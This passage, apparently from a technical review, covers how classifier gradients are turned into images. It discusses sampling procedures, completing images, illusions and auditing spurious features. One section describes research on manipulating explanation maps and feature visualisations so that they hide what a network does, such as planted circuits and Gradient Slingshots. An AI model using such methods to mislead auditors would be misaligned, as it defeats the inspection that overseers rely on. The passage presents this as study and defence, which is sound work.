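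Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose explanation maps showed the number 42 whatever the input, while classification accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. This manipulation can change the class probabilities at inputs away from the data, so it can also alter the label gradient, unlike shifting all the logits by the same amount.

### Protecting the gradients

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface. In the loan example, this gives the same result before and after the manipulation. For images, one has to estimate the surface from nearby training images or with an autoencoder. The projected maps were much harder to manipulate, even for networks trained specifically to alter them. But estimating the surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues consider ImageNet a challenge.

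Projection has two further limits. It removes the part of the gradient that points from a noisy image back to the surface, and a sampler needs that part. It also protects a logit gradient only if the logits stay the same on the data. Adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit can change them there without affecting any decision. Projecting the label gradient or the gradient of a difference between logits avoids the second problem.

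Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, use such a difference. They modify Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds its map from the gradient of a logit with respect to a late layer of the network. Instead of the logit of class c, they differentiate

f_c − (average logit of the other classes)

They report that, on four ImageNet networks, this closely reproduced the ordinary maps before manipulation and was significantly more resistant to manipulation. The close match makes sense if the average of all the logits is near zero, as weight decay encourages, because the difference is then nearly proportional to f_c. Shifting all the logits equally can't affect the difference, but a manipulator can still alter it away from the data surface, as Anders and colleagues' theorem allows.

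Averaging gradients over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, also makes manipulation harder. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of top-5 accuracy to get convincing false maps from SmoothGrad. Averaging also helps against altered inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a ReLU network's output is continuous but its gradient jumps between linear regions, so a tiny change to an image can change the map without changing the prediction. Such attacks remain a problem for newer models, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes how they can alter the maps of CLIP models in targeted ways while preserving the predictions.

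### False pictures from a climb

Feature visualisation starts from noise and follows a gradient to find an image that strongly activates some part of a network. Applied to a logit, it climbs the implied density without adding noise at each step. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added to an image network a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from pictures made by such a climb. The circuit passes on the normal output for photographs and a different output for synthetic pictures, so the climb ends at an image the manipulator chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

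An inspector could notice the extra circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid this by retraining the existing weights. Between the usual starting points and a target image t, they train the output to follow

−(γ/2)‖t − x‖² + constant

where γ is a positive number. Its gradient is γ(t − x), so every step leads towards t. This is also the score of a Gaussian with mean t and variance 1/γ, so the retraining in effect plants a false density between the noise and the target. A second loss term keeps the network's responses to real images nearly unchanged. The climb reproduced the target almost perfectly in small networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it reproduced features of the target, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur, but not the whole composition. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a simple defence and report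 that it recovers what the output really responds to.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an unaltered network. They compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. In the first two-thirds of its layers, a class's photographs and its visualisation produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of different classes. The activations became more similar only in the last third. So a network can give a visualisation the right label while processing it differently from a photograph.

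They also prove that knowing which inputs produce a function's highest and lowest outputs does not guarantee better than trivial predictions of its output for other inputs, even if the function is known to be a neural network. This worst-case result concerns only those two inputs. A large, varied set of samples contains more information, but a circuit that detects synthetic images could falsify those samples too.

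Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations are useful for exploring a network but not for confirming how it works, and that an outside auditor should not rely on them. The same caution applies to gradients. If an auditor finds yellow grass in the gradients of a zebra classifier, they can test whether the label probability depends on it by changing the grass in real photographs. If the gradients show no grass, the auditor still has to run the same test, because the owner may have hidden it. The edited photographs should look natural, since a network can behave differently on recognisably artificial inputs.

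## Drawing samples and completing images with a classifier's gradients

An auditor looking for yellow grass in a zebra classifier's gradients first has to turn the gradients into pictures. Several procedures do this, and they can produce very different pictures from the same gradients.

### Climbing and sampling

The simplest procedure is gradient ascent on a logit, also known as activation maximisation. Starting from some image, one repeats

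x ← x + η∇f_i(x)

where η is the step size. The climb has no randomness of its own, so each starting image leads to exactly one result. If the implied density has peaks, the climb ends at or near one of them, and many different starts may end at the same image. If it has none, the pixels run to the limits of their range. Either way, the results are not samples from the implied density.

A peak can also look unlike a typical sample. In a Gaussian distribution over N independent coordinates with variance 1, almost every sample lies at a distance of about √N from the peak. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55. If the photographs of a class followed a Gaussian, the peak would be their average, a blurry image unlike any of the actual photographs.

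Langevin sampling halves the gradient step and adds noise of variance η. If the implied density has a finite integral, the points eventually follow that density, apart from an error caused by the nonzero step size. For the noisy positive class of the running example, which has mean 2 and variance 2, a long run gives the correct mean but a variance of 16/(8 − η) instead of 2, which is 2.03 for η = 0.1 and 2.29 for η = 1.

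The Metropolis-Hastings test removes this error by rejecting some of the steps. It requires the ratio of the densities at the new and old points, which a classifier provides as exp(f_i(x′) − f_i(x)). This is an advantage over a denoiser, which provides only the score. Most researchers leave the test out when the steps are small, as Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*.

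Langevin sampling along the label gradient targets a density proportional to p(i|x) instead. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, as pixel values do, the sampler draws almost evenly from all inputs the classifier confidently assigns to the class, however rare they are. For images, most of these inputs may look like static.

### A sampler that sets its own noise level

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli generated images with a denoiser that works at any noise level without being told what it is. For pixel values between 0 and 1, their procedure is:

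1. Start from random pixels with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Denoise the image x, call the correction d, and estimate the noise level as σ = ‖d‖/√N.
3. Replace x by x + hd + γε, where h is a fraction between 0 and 1 and γ² = [(1 − βh)² − (1 − h)²]σ².
4. Repeat until σ falls below 0.01.

The formula for γ controls how fast the noise disappears. Taking a fraction h of the correction leaves noise of about (1 − h)σ, and adding fresh noise raises it to (1 − βh)σ. With β = 1 there is no fresh noise, and an image typically appears in fewer than 40 steps. Smaller values of β take longer but, according to Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, give smoother and more probable images. The fraction h starts at 0.01 and grows during the run.

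Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli describe this as a climb towards highly probable images rather than as Langevin sampling. With an exact denoiser, a correct estimate of σ and small steps, however, it samples from the distribution of clean images. By the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity, the movement hd is hσ² times the score, and one can split it into two parts:

- The part βhσ² times the score turns samples at noise level σ into samples at the slightly lower level (1 − βh)σ.
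- The part (1 − β)hσ² times the score, together with fresh noise of variance 2(1 − β)hσ², is a Langevin step at the current noise level. For small h, γ² has exactly this value.

This explains why the sampler gives varied images even without adding fresh noise. It climbs a density that sharpens as the noise falls, so it never settles on the peak of any one density. In practice, the denoiser is imperfect and the later steps are large. The estimate of σ is also slightly low, because the correction does not remove all the noise. A standard denoiser for CIFAR-10 leaves about an eighth of the noise variance at a noise level of 25 out of 255, which would make the estimate about 6% too low.

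The table compares the procedures on the running example, using very small steps and long runs. In the first four rows, the inputs must stay between −10 and 10. The procedure in the last row starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100 and uses β = 1. The positive class has mean 2, with variance 2 when noisy and variance 1 when clean.

| Procedure | Mean of results | Variance of results |
|---|---|---|
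| Climb on the bare logit +x | 10 | 0 |
| Climb on the true log density of the noisy class | 2 | 0 |
| Langevin sampling along the label gradient | 4.96 | 8.7 |
| Langevin sampling along the score of the noisy class | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse-to-fine sampling with an exact denoiser | 1.80 | 0.99 |

The last mean is slightly low because the run started around 0 instead of 2.

A classifier can't replace the denoiser in this procedure. Multiplying an ideal classifier's label gradient by σ² gives only the change that knowing the label makes to the denoised image, which is usually far smaller than the noise. The sampler's noise estimate would therefore be close to zero, and it would stop while the image was still noisy.

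### Filling in missing pixels

To complete a damaged photograph, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli change only the correction d. They keep the denoiser's correction at each missing pixel and use the known value minus the current one at each known pixel. Different random starts gave different, plausible completions of a missing block of 30 by 30 pixels.

These completions do not exactly follow the distribution of the missing pixels given the known ones. The denoiser receives a noisy version of the known pixels, although their exact values are available, so the early steps use less information than they could. This discrepancy disappears as the noise falls, but the broad shapes are already set by then.

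Santurkar and colleagues filled in missing patches with a robust classifier instead. They replaced a patch of 60 by 60 pixels with the photograph's average colour, then changed the image x′ to minimise

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) outside the patch‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss, x is the damaged photograph and λ sets the penalty for changing pixels outside the patch. The label y has to be known, though the classifier can usually guess it from the rest of the photograph. Many results resembled the originals. Some of the failures were plausible pictures with different content, while others were obviously wrong.

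Filling a patch by following the classifier's gradient optimizes the patch instead of sampling it, so it doesn't show how probable different fillings are. The loss also falls whenever the patch makes the label more certain, whether or not the patch fits the surrounding image. If the rest of the photograph already makes the label certain, an ideal classifier provides almost no gradient for filling the patch.

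Santurkar and colleagues also used their classifier to sharpen photographs that had been shrunk eightfold. The results were closer to the originals than those from ordinary interpolation, at 21.53 decibels compared with 21.30. That is only about 5% less squared error, but the pictures looked considerably sharper.

### How much a robust classifier contributes

The images that Santurkar and colleagues generated from scratch also depended on their starting points. For ImageNet, they took 60 steps of length 1 and kept the result within a distance of 40 from the seed. That limit is more than 13 times the distance of 3 within which they had trained the classifier to resist attacks, but spread over 150,528 pixel values, it allows an average change of only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

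Much of an image's colour and layout must therefore come from its seed. Santurkar and colleagues drew the seeds for each class from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of that class, shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. The classifier adds the fur, feathers and edges that make the blurry seed look like an animal.

The robust classifier's lead over BigGAN in Inception Score did not extend to CIFAR-10.

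| Source of images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP, an older generator | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The ImageNet comparison also mixes image sizes. BigGAN's score is for 256×256 images, while the classifier's images are 224×224. At 128×128, BigGAN's score falls to 166.5.

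### Images from networks that are not robust

With CLIP models that are not robust, the procedure has to do more of the work. In Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker write the image as

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

where P_r is a layer of r by r pixels, enlarged to full size before the layers are added. Each step raises the similarity between the image and a text description, averaged over 32 copies. The copies differ by random shifts of up to 56 pixels and by added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Fort and Whitaker usually averaged over three CLIP models too, but found that one was enough.

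In a comparison for a single prompt, several models and altered copies produced some structure but no coherent picture when used without the layers. Adding the layers produced a natural-looking image. Fort and Whitaker state that neither the layers nor the altered copies are sufficient alone.

They also point out that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, as it does in photographs. But the layers can produce this spectrum without any help from the network. Suppose there is a layer for every size from 1 to 224. A step changes each pixel of layer r by the sum of the image gradient over the area that the pixel covers, which is (224/r)² image pixels. A pattern with k cycles across the image mostly cancels in this sum unless the layer has more than about 2k pixels on a side. Before the tanh, a step of size η therefore multiplies the pattern in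 the gradient by roughly

η Σ_(r>2k) (224/r)² ≈ η 224²/(2k)

for patterns much coarser than a pixel. The pattern's amplitude is proportional to 1/k, so its power is proportional to 1/k². Even a gradient of pure static would give an image with about the spectrum of a photograph. The match is thus no evidence that CLIP has learned the statistics of photographs.

Theory also gives a reason to expect CLIP to need such help. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. Choosing between images removes shift freedom, because adding a function of the image to every similarity would change the choice. But in the ideal case, the similarity of image x and text t, suitably scaled, is log p(t|x) − log p(t) plus a constant. Its gradient is then a label gradient, which lacks the score of all images. The layers, shifts and noise crudely substitute for that score.

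The CLIP network determines what the picture shows. The procedure was the same for a volcano in Iceland and for Cambridge on a winter night, so the differences between these pictures come from CLIP. Four runs for each prompt gave different views of the same kind of scene. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed images from CLIP's 512-number summaries, recovering the main objects, colours and layout. The choice of CLIP model also matters, since some made much worse pictures than others for no obvious reason.

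An image can have a high similarity to a description without showing the thing described. Fort and Whitaker had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" because the optimisation otherwise tended to write the description into the image. They also added phrases such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the style. Their evidence is all example pictures, and they report no Inception Score or Fréchet distance.

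### Short runs that never converge

Gradient ascent with added noise doesn't produce samples from the implied density if the run stops too early. Nijkamp and colleagues studied this in energy-based models of images, training single-output networks by comparing photographs with the images reached by Langevin runs. After 100 steps from random pixels, the runs gave realistic and varied digits, flowers and faces. When the runs continued, the images became oversaturated and their energy fell far below that of photographs, so the model assigned them much higher probability. Longer runs had the same effect in models from earlier studies, including one trained on ImageNet with labels.

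This happened because training used only the images that the runs had reached after 100 steps. It scaled the networks' gradients so that 100 steps covered the average distance from random pixels to a photograph. The paths were nearly straight, and training with more steps made each step shorter instead of letting the runs settle. The networks had learned a fixed-length route from random pixels to photographs, so Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that they should not be called approximate densities of the data.

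They confirmed this with two-dimensional distributions, where they could see the whole learned density. With too little noise, the points produced by 100-step runs were distributed like the data, but the learned density was much too concentrated. With about 12 times as much noise and 500 steps, the learned density closely matched the true one.

Sampling small photographs, with pixel values from −1 to 1, required noise of about 0.015 per step. When each training update ran 500 sampling steps, continuing from stored images, the networks learned densities that still produced realistic images after long sampling runs. Starting from noise at each update would have taken about 20,000 steps.

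Training an ordinary classifier never compares its sampling runs with photographs, so it doesn't ensure that even short runs end at realistic images. The experimenter decides when to stop, often by looking at the pictures. The stopping rule is therefore part of the generator, as are the 60 steps and the distance of 40 in Santurkar and colleagues' experiment.

### Checking where a picture comes from

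The distribution of samples from converged Langevin runs should not depend on where the runs started, so runs from random pixels, photographs of horses and photographs of zebras should all produce the same distribution. They often don't, because Langevin runs rarely cross between separate regions of high density. Runs that stay near their starting photographs can show what the density is like near those photographs, but not how much probability each region has.

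Longer runs reveal the failure that Nijkamp and colleagues found. Another check is to compare the average logit of the generated images with that of real photographs. The two averages are equal if the implied density matches the data and the run has converged. Equal averages do not prove that both conditions hold, however, because Nijkamp and colleagues' short runs had roughly the same energy as photographs during training.

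There is a sharper test that requires no photographs. For any density that vanishes far away, integration by parts gives

E[(x − a)·∇ log p(x)] = −N

for every fixed point a, where N is the number of input dimensions. Samples from a classifier's implied density for a class must therefore give an average of −N when one uses the logit gradient, up to the error from finite steps. In the running example, the true score gives −E[(x − 2)²]/2 = −1, as it should. The images at the end of a climb give an average near zero if they are at a peak. Like a comparison of logits, this test can reject a sampler but can't prove that it has converged.

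Running the same procedure on a network with random weights shows what the procedure and the architecture contribute without training. This control would be especially informative for Direct Ascent Synthesis, where the layers alone should give a natural-looking spectrum, but Fort and Whitaker do not report one. If random weights gave soft, cloud-like shapes and CLIP's trained weights gave a volcano, the volcano would come from what CLIP learned.

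A second classifier can show whether a picture has features that other classifiers also recognise. It should have a different architecture and different training data. Images optimised for one network often fool similar networks, which is how Santurkar and colleagues explain their high Inception Score. If every zebra in both training sets stood on yellow grass, both classifiers may label a picture of yellow grass as a zebra.

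Augustin (2024), in *DiG-IN: Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks*, generated images that one classifier assigned to a class with high confidence and another did not. Comparing an adversarially robust classifier with an ordinary one revealed the robust classifier's known preference for shape. A diffusion model keeps the images realistic, so the differences between the classifiers are easier to see than in images made by gradient ascent on the pixels.

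### Starting from a given image

A classifier's gradients can also be applied to an existing image to see how the network would complete it. Toosi and Miller (2024) did this with visual illusions in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*. One was the Kanizsa square, in which four discs, each missing a quarter, make people see a white square whose edges are mostly not drawn. Another was Rubin's vase, which people can see as a vase or two faces in profile.

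Their method, later called Generative Inference, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the activations a of an early layer:

a ← a + αe

Here α is the step size and e is the normalised error signal that backpropagation sends to that layer. Training uses the same signal to update the weights. If the layer is the image, the rule performs gradient ascent on the pixels. The error can be measured against a target label or the network's first response to the image.

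Toosi's *Generative Inference Demo* offers two objectives. "IncreaseConfidence" moves away from the class that the network initially finds least likely. Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion, which Toosi presented at a workshop in 2025, moves away from the network's representation of a noisy copy of the image. In symbols, if h(x) is the list of features at a chosen layer and x₀ is the given image, this amounts to

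x ← x + α∇‖h(x) − h(x₀ + νε)‖² + τε′

The noise ε has strength ν and stays the same throughout the run, while ε′ has strength τ and is redrawn at each step. A limit on the total change keeps the result close to the given image.

The results are not samples from a known distribution. The user sets the step size and the scale of the fresh noise separately, so their ratio may not be the one Langevin sampling requires, and the run stops after a chosen number of steps.

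### The claimed link to the data distribution

In *Illusions as features* (2024), Toosi and Miller claim that the propagated errors of a robust ResNet-50 approximate ∇ log p(x|y), the score of a class. If the error is the cross-entropy, an ideal classifier's error signal for label y, taken in the direction that lowers the loss, is the label gradient, which equals the class score minus the score of all the data. The claim is therefore exact only where the log density of all inputs is flat. In the running example, it holds at x = 0, but at x = 3 the label gradient and the class score have opposite signs. The density of photographs is far from flat, and robust training does not add the missing score of all the data.

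A later preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, makes the weaker claim that, under certain assumptions, gradients of the classification error approximate directions that are "informative about the data distribution". An ideal classifier of noisy inputs fits this description, because its label gradient is a difference of two denoisers. For a trained network, the claim also requires the probabilities to have accurate slopes at the image in question, which is doubtful for a Kanizsa square because it is unlike any training photograph. On their project page, *Generative Inference*, Toosi and Miller nevertheless describe the updates as moving towards interpretations that are more probable under the learned prior.

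The objective of moving away from the least likely class k has its own interpretation. For an ideal classifier of inputs with noise level σ, the direction is

−∇ log p_σ(k|x) = (E[x₀|x] − E[x₀|x, k]) / σ²

where x₀ now stands for the unknown clean image. Each step adds what the denoiser expects in general and removes what it expects of class k. This direction does not vanish when the network is confident, unlike the gradient for the most likely class. But anything that the denoiser adds with and without the label cancels. If every plausible reading of the four discs includes a white square, the square's edges are in both estimates and the gradient doesn't show them.

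Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion is further from a score. Suppose the network has a single feature, h(x) = x, and the input is 3. The direction of the update then depends on the noise and not on the data. If the noisy copy is at 4, the update moves the input left, towards the mean of the positive class, but if the copy is at 2, it moves the input right, away from the mean.

With nonlinear features, a systematic part remains. Averaged over many noisy copies, the first step is proportional to

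J(x₀)ᵀ (h(x₀) − E[h(x₀ + νε)])

where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the image. The step strengthens features that noise weakens and weakens features that noise strengthens. If noise weakens a network's response to edges, the update will strengthen faint edges. This could produce contours in a Kanizsa figure whether or not the network has learned how probable a square is.

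### Kanizsa squares and Rubin's vase

Toosi and Miller ran their method on a ResNet-50 trained for robust recognition of ImageNet objects. For the Kanizsa square, pictures of the activity after 20 and 40 steps show edge-like patterns around the white area. According to a thread about the work that Olianezhad (2025) reposted, the least likely class was "trolleybus", moving away from it gradually created the contours, and the network's label changed from "plectrum" to "lampshade", with higher confidence.

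According to the thread, three other architectures trained on ImageNet also produced contours, while the same architectures trained on faces or places did not. *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* likewise reports that networks trained only on faces or scenes do not produce Kanizsa illusions. For Rubin's vase, the ImageNet network produced vase-like patterns, and a ResNet-50 trained to recognise faces produced facial features.

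These comparisons are useful controls because they keep the image, algorithm and architecture the same, so the differences must come from training. But they don't show that the gradients follow the score of the data. A face classifier's labels are all faces, so any change that distinguishes one label from another is likely to be a change to a face. Its label gradient would show facial features even if it contained no information about how probable faces are.

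The networks trained on places failed, which is evidence against the idea that a general prior over natural images produces the contours. Photographs of places are full of straight edges and surfaces that partly hide others, so a prior learned from them should complete the square too. The failure is easier to explain if the gradients mainly carry information that separates the training labels. The networks may also have differed in how well their training or the chosen settings suited the test.

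### Pictures and measurements

The published evidence on both figures is qualitative. Toosi and Miller show the contours, vases and faces as pictures, without measuring contour strength or comparing the results with figures that produce no illusion. The demo also loads a separate set of "optimal parameters" for each illusion. If someone chose those settings by looking for the expected effect, the effect is weaker evidence than it would be with settings fixed in advance.

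The preprint also compares the method with recordings from the brain. As in early visual areas, layers that receive feedback respond late to an illusion, and these responses disappear when the feedback is cut. But in this algorithm, only the error signal can change anything after the first pass, so the late responses and their disappearance follow from the design, whatever the network has learned.

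*Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) measured such an effect in a recurrent network trained to detect squares. Over 50 time steps, the network's average probability for "square" rose by more than 40% when discs formed an illusory square. It also rose by about 20% for the control figures, in which the same discs faced outwards or in random directions, so only part of the larger rise can be attributed to the illusion.

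*Finding Closure* tested whether ordinary networks detect the illusory contour in Kanizsa triangles in a single forward pass, using a measure based on the similarity of their responses. ResNet-50, AlexNet and Inception V3 did not, and six other networks showed only small effects. This is compatible with Toosi and Miller's results, because the contours they found appear only after repeated updates, but the measure may also have missed a weak effect.

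One could test Generative Inference by measuring how much the brightness changes along the missing edges, then subtracting the change at the same places when the discs face outwards. One would repeat this with many noise patterns and with a network with random weights. The noise must not be too strong. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that, under heavy noise, gradual background changes leaked into the small regions under study, creating activation differences that were unrelated to the illusion and sometimes reversed the sign of the effect.

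## What samples reveal about spurious features and shortcuts

If a picture generated with a zebra classifier's gradients shows yellow grass, an auditor will want to know whether the classifier relies on the grass. An example small enough to work out the ideal classifier by hand shows how much a gradient can reveal about this.

### An object and its background

Suppose that two numbers describe each photograph. The object feature x_1 measures how striped the animal is, with a mean of +1 for zebras and −1 for horses. The background feature x_2 measures how yellow the ground is, with a mean of +2 for zebras and −2 for horses. Both features have variance 1 and are independent within each class, and the classes are equally common. Subtracting the log densities gives the ideal log odds of a zebra:

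½[(x_1 + 1)² − (x_1 − 1)² + (x_2 + 2)² − (x_2 − 2)²] = 2(x_1 + 2x_2)

The label gradient for "zebra" is the probability of "horse" times (2, 4), so it weights the background twice as heavily as the object at every input.

This classifier is right on 98.7% of photographs like those in the training set. A classifier that used only the ground would be right on 97.7% of them, and one that used only the animal on 84.1%, so training rewards the shortcut of relying on the ground. The classifier gives a typical zebra on green pasture, with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −2, a zebra probability of only 0.25%.

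These numbers alone can't show that the ground is the spurious feature, because that depends on what the labels mean, which a person has to supply. If the labels named two types of grassland instead of two animals, the ideal classifier and its gradient would be the same, but the stripes would be the spurious feature.

The gradient also does not show what the classes have in common. Suppose all the photographs come from one zoo, and the height of a fence has mean 5 and variance 1 in both classes. The terms for fence height then cancel in the log odds.

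| Feature | Mean for zebras | Mean for horses | Gradient of the log odds | Typical value in a sample of zebra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +1 | −1 | 2 | about 1 |
| Yellow ground | +2 | −2 | 4 | about 2 |
| Fence | 5 | 5 | 0 | about 5 |

A sample from the density of zebra photographs shows both the grass and the fence, although only the grass affects the decision.

### Finding features in ImageNet classifiers

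Real photographs don't come with a short list of features, so *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) takes its features from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A logit's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of that layer's 2,048 features, so we can follow a single feature's gradient to see what the feature responds to.

For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the logit and kept the five features with the largest products. They showed online workers the five photographs that activated each feature most, along with heatmaps and copies altered to strengthen the feature. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires.

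The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

To check whether ordinary classifiers also depend on these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the corresponding regions of photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of "drake" images correctly. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Averaged over the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

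Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method can't find signals that have no location in the image. A feature can also rank highly without affecting any decision, because of shift freedom.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of features instead. For each class, they multiplied the features of all the training images by the class's weights and found the directions in which these products vary most. The class's logit is then a constant plus one contribution from each direction. Some directions correspond to subgroups of the training images, such as the 15% of "hummingbird" images with a visible bird feeder.

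For each direction, they started from a plain grey image and raised its contribution over 200 steps, staying within a distance of 30. The grey image contains no feeder to strengthen, so if one appears without a bird and the classifier confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough for that label. Inspecting ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes took one person about 13 hours. After a second check, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

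The strongest evidence came from real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of nine million images for ones that contained a spurious feature but not the object associated with it. They found pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas that the robust classifier and three ordinary ones all mislabeled. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were labeled "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

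They then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. Their score, which is 1 at best, is the chance that a classifier gives a random test photograph of the class a higher class probability than a random photograph with only the spurious feature. The last column shows the score after subtracting the spurious directions' positive contributions from the logits, which requires no retraining.

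| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L, pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Pre-training on more classes helps, perhaps because the larger training set has separate labels for feeders and eucalyptus. The scores don't measure how often such errors occur in practice, because the collection includes only photographs that misled at least two of four classifiers.

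### Editing a photograph until the decision changes

A visual counterfactual is a slightly changed, realistic version of a photograph that the classifier assigns to another class. In the example, the smallest change that brings the zebra on green pasture to even odds adds 0.6 to the stripes and 1.2 to the yellowness of the ground. Because this change follows the gradient, it reveals the classifier's shortcut, which is to rely more on the color of the ground than on the stripes.

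Changing pixels directly to raise an ordinary classifier's log p(y|x) produces patterns that people cannot interpret. DiG-IN (Augustin et al.) avoids this by generating the image with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a differentiable function of the starting noise and the text input at each step. The method adjusts these inputs to raise log p(y|x) minus a penalty on changes to the original photograph, and keeps both networks' weights fixed.

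In a user study, people preferred these counterfactuals to those of an earlier diffusion method in 59.5% of cases and preferred the earlier ones in 18.1%. They judged 76.0% of the new images realistic, compared with 40.4% of the earlier ones. These figures measure how convincing the images are, not whether they help people find shortcuts.

The penalty also affects what a counterfactual can show. Augustin and colleagues allow large changes to the object but penalise changes to the background. If the ground value in the example has to stay at −2, the stripe value must rise from 1 to 4 to reach even odds, and 4 is three standard deviations above the zebra mean. The auditor would see an unusually stripy zebra and no sign that the classifier depends on the grass.

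To study backgrounds, Augustin and colleagues reversed the penalty so that the surroundings could change while the object stayed the same. They used this method on test photographs to raise or lower features that workers in Singla and Feizi's study had judged spurious.

| Test photograph | Background feature | Class probability before | Feature raised | Feature lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first image | Sand | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
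| Fiddler crab, second image | Sand | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Prairie chicken, first image | Dry grass | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Prairie chicken, second image | Dry grass | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The animals hardly changed, so the sand and the grass probably account for most of the effect. Changing the pixels without a diffusion model activated the sand feature more strongly but produced artificial patterns and lowered the probability of "fiddler crab" to zero. An image that strongly activates a feature can therefore still mislead readers about what the feature does in photographs.

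They also tested features from Neuhaus and colleagues' list. Strengthening the "fireboat" feature raised the fireboat probability from 0.00 to 0.97 in a photograph of a grey whale and from 0.22 to 0.99 in one of a pirate ship. Strengthening the "great white shark" feature in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator changed the water around them, but raised the shark probability to only 0.29 and 0.41, respectively.

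Augustin and colleagues also generated images on which a CLIP model, which compares images with class names, disagreed with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The images suggested that CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and any spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They tested this on real photographs from the web, and CLIP made the same errors. It also labels 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge".

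### What a robust copy or a diffusion model adds

An auditor who can't get readable pictures from a deployed classifier may train a robust copy on the same photographs. But the copy is a different network and may use different features. Neuhaus and colleagues show that many features carry over to ordinary classifiers, but the robust ResNet-50 scores far below the ordinary classifiers in the table. Part of the reason may be that this network was used to choose the photographs, but a second robust ResNet-50 that was not used to choose them scored 0.651. Both networks are also much less accurate than the others. This alone can lower the score, because a less accurate classifier also gives real hummingbirds lower probabilities.

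The DiG-IN images on which a robust vision transformer and an ordinary one disagree are more direct evidence that the features can differ. In the eight published examples, the animals and vegetables kept their shape but lost most of their texture. The robust network gave the intended class a probability between 0.66 and 0.92, while the ordinary network never gave it more than 0.06. An audit of the robust copy would therefore miss a shortcut based on fine texture in the ordinary network.

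A diffusion model can mislead in the opposite way, by adding features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier in the zebra example uses only the stripes, with log odds 2x_1, and the diffusion model has learned the density of all the photographs perfectly. Combining the two gives samples from a density proportional to p(x) p(zebra|x_1). The average yellowness of the ground in these samples is 1.1, compared with 0 without the classifier, because the classifier favors stripes, which makes zebras more common, and the diffusion model puts zebras on yellow grass. If the classifier used both stripes and yellowness, the average would be 2. Yellow grass appears in both cases, so its presence doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

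Text prompts can strengthen this effect. When Augustin and colleagues compare classifiers, they start from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, so the diffusion model sets a typical background before the classifier has any influence. Comparing the result with an image generated from the same prompt and noise without the classifier, as they do in some figures, shows what changes when the classifier is added. But the classifier can still change the background indirectly by making the animal more distinct, so editing only the grass in a real photograph is a safer test.

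Augustin and colleagues search over the diffusion model's inputs instead of a fixed list of attributes, so they can find failures that nobody thought to describe. But they will miss any shortcut that relies on features the diffusion model can't generate.

### Removing patches from photographs

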